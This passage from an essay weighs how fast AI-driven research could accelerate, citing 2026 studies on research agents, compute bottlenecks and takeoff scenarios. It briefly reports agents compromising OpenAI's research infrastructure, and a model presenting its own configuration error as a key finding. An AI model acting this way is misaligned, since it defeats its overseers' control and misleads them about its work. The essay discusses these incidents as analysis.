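The results from ordinary research work are less impressive. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models mostly reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. They had trouble identifying the important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. A separate Epoch study of innovation, *Can AI automate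 AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), answers "No", based on early evidence.

These findings don't contradict the mathematical ones. OpenAI and Anthropic published successes, some of them from internal models, whereas Epoch measured the typical performance of publicly available models. For inventing notations, the best attempts matter more than the typical ones, because a culture needs to invent place value only once. But somebody has to recognise the good attempt. A proof checker can verify that a proof is correct, but there is no similar check for whether a concept will be useful, and the models that Epoch tested seem weak at that kind of judgement.

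### Must accumulation be slow?

Human notations spread slowly, even when they are much better than the ones they replace. Fibonacci explained the digits 0 to 9 to European readers in 1202, and some European accounts still used Roman numerals more than three centuries later. Each person had to learn the new digits separately, and merchants had little reason to switch before the people they traded with.

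Both delays in the sceptical argument come from facts about human lives rather than about notations, so neither has to apply to AI systems. If a model writes a useful program library or set of definitions, other models can have copies within seconds. They can use it straight away if their prompts explain it, and developers can later include it in training. Once a network has learned a notation, every copy of that network can use it too.

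However, copying doesn't speed up selection. Hutchins and Hazlehurst's citizens copied bad artefacts as easily as good ones, which held the population back when they chose artefacts at random. A group of AI agents that shared everything immediately could spread a bad idea as fast as a good one. We should therefore expect useful ideas to accumulate quickly where tests are quick and reliable, and more slowly where the only test is a long experiment.

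Mathematics fits this expectation well. OpenAI's October release included Lean certificates for some of its results, so mathematicians could be fairly sure of those before any of them understood the proofs. A month and a half later, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a problem about algebraic circuits that had been open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two proofs. Both show that circuits for a function called the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the input size, though their bounds differ somewhat. The two companies may have finished so close together because existing mathematics already contained most of what they needed, although OpenAI may also have hurried out a proof it had ready.

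Work on AI itself is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

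The rates roughly doubled or more in seven months, but they differed greatly between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code to run finished models. Code is easy to copy and fairly easy to test, but these properties aren't enough to make a task easy for an agent.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. If researchers learned which tasks to hand over, part of the gain came from how they organised the work, not from the network. Changes to the agents' scaffolds may also have helped.

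Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that such abilities are improving fast, and add that they are getting harder to measure. Even Epoch's unflattering results were improving. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the two leading models an average of 65% in the October round of tests, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

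### Experiments and computing power

Faster reasoning speeds up research only where reasoning is the slow part. In the example based on Good's argument, each machine takes half as long as the last to design its successor. Suppose that every design also needs a six-month training run and test, and that this time doesn't shrink:

| Design | Months of design | Total so far | Months with a six-month experiment | Total so far |
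|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 12 | 36 | 18 | 48 |
| Third | 6 | 42 | 12 | 60 |
| Fourth | 3 | 45 | 9 | 69 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 46.5 | 7.5 | 76.5 |

All later designs would fit into the remaining six weeks if they needed no experiments, but experiments make every new machine take at least six months, however clever its designer is. Design speed would still double about twice a year, which is very fast, but the doubling would be steady rather than explosive.

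Similarly, OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that within a single research project, researchers will spend more of their time on whatever agents are worst at, and that these tasks will become the bottlenecks. A 100-day project might involve 50 days of coding and analysis, 30 days of waiting for experiments, and 20 days of deciding what to do. Agents that made the coding and analysis ten times faster would cut the project to 55 days, and even if they did that part instantly, it would still take 50. Further gains would have to come from the experiments or the decisions, and in August planning still made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote at OpenAI.

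The same report calls computing power another limit, which may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model in response to a security problem, and the share of chips used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. They would presumably have had less use for those chips if computing power had been plentiful.

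Agents themselves also need computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of it a day through agents in mid-August and $2,400 in October, though part of the rise may come from a switch to more expensive models. Researchers seem to think the agents are worth it. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their best agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, though answers to hypothetical questions like this are often unreliable.

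People who expect a fast takeoff reasonably reply that better reasoning can reduce the need for experiments. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments, notice sooner that a run has failed, or get the same result from a smaller model. OpenAI's agents already help, because they are good at fixing problems with the company's research software. Several teams that held help sessions for such problems saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

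Epoch found a case that suggests the opposite. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. More computing power would only have repeated the mistake. How far reasoning can replace experiments probably depends on judgement, which both OpenAI's and Epoch's results suggest is among the slower abilities to improve.

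New mathematics could also speed up computing. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and OpenAI's October results included a method of multiplying *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, down from roughly *n*^2.37, by what Aaronson calls a completely different approach. But these exponents describe how the number of steps grows as matrices get arbitrarily large. Earlier record-holding methods were slower than simple ones at any size people actually use, and the new one may well be too.

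People can also decide to slow down. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release while it strengthened its safeguards. Better networks or notations could have prevented that delay only by making the agents more trustworthy.

### How fast each kind of improvement could go

The expected speed of a takeoff depends on which part of the system one thinks is improving:

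| What improves | What limits it | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | the notations and tools it inherited | fast gains, then levelling off at an unknown height |
| A network that also writes its own notations and tools | how quickly it can tell good ones from bad | fast gains in mathematics and some programming, slower ones where tests are slow |
| An AI company, with its agents, staff and computers | the slowest step in its research | acceleration that comes in jumps, as the company removes one bottleneck after another |
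| Civilisation | factories, power supply, institutions and the time people need to learn | gradual acceleration, unless AI systems take over most of these as well |

The sceptical argument applies only to the first row, where researchers train larger networks on the same material and give them no new tools or checkers. No leading company works that way, but if one did, we would expect the gains to shrink eventually. That point does not seem close, because in 2026 AI systems solved very old mathematical problems largely in notations that people had already developed.

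Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second and third rows. Anyone who expects an explosion has to show that the gains compound, meaning that concepts and tools from one round make the next round of invention easier by more than the problems get harder. Few experiments have tested this directly. One could take the definitions a model wrote for one hard proof, give them to a copy of the same model, and see whether it solves more problems in other areas than it does with human definitions alone. Repeating this over many rounds with fixed weights would extend Hutchins and Hazlehurst's simulation to a notation that can improve and far more than one rule to discover.
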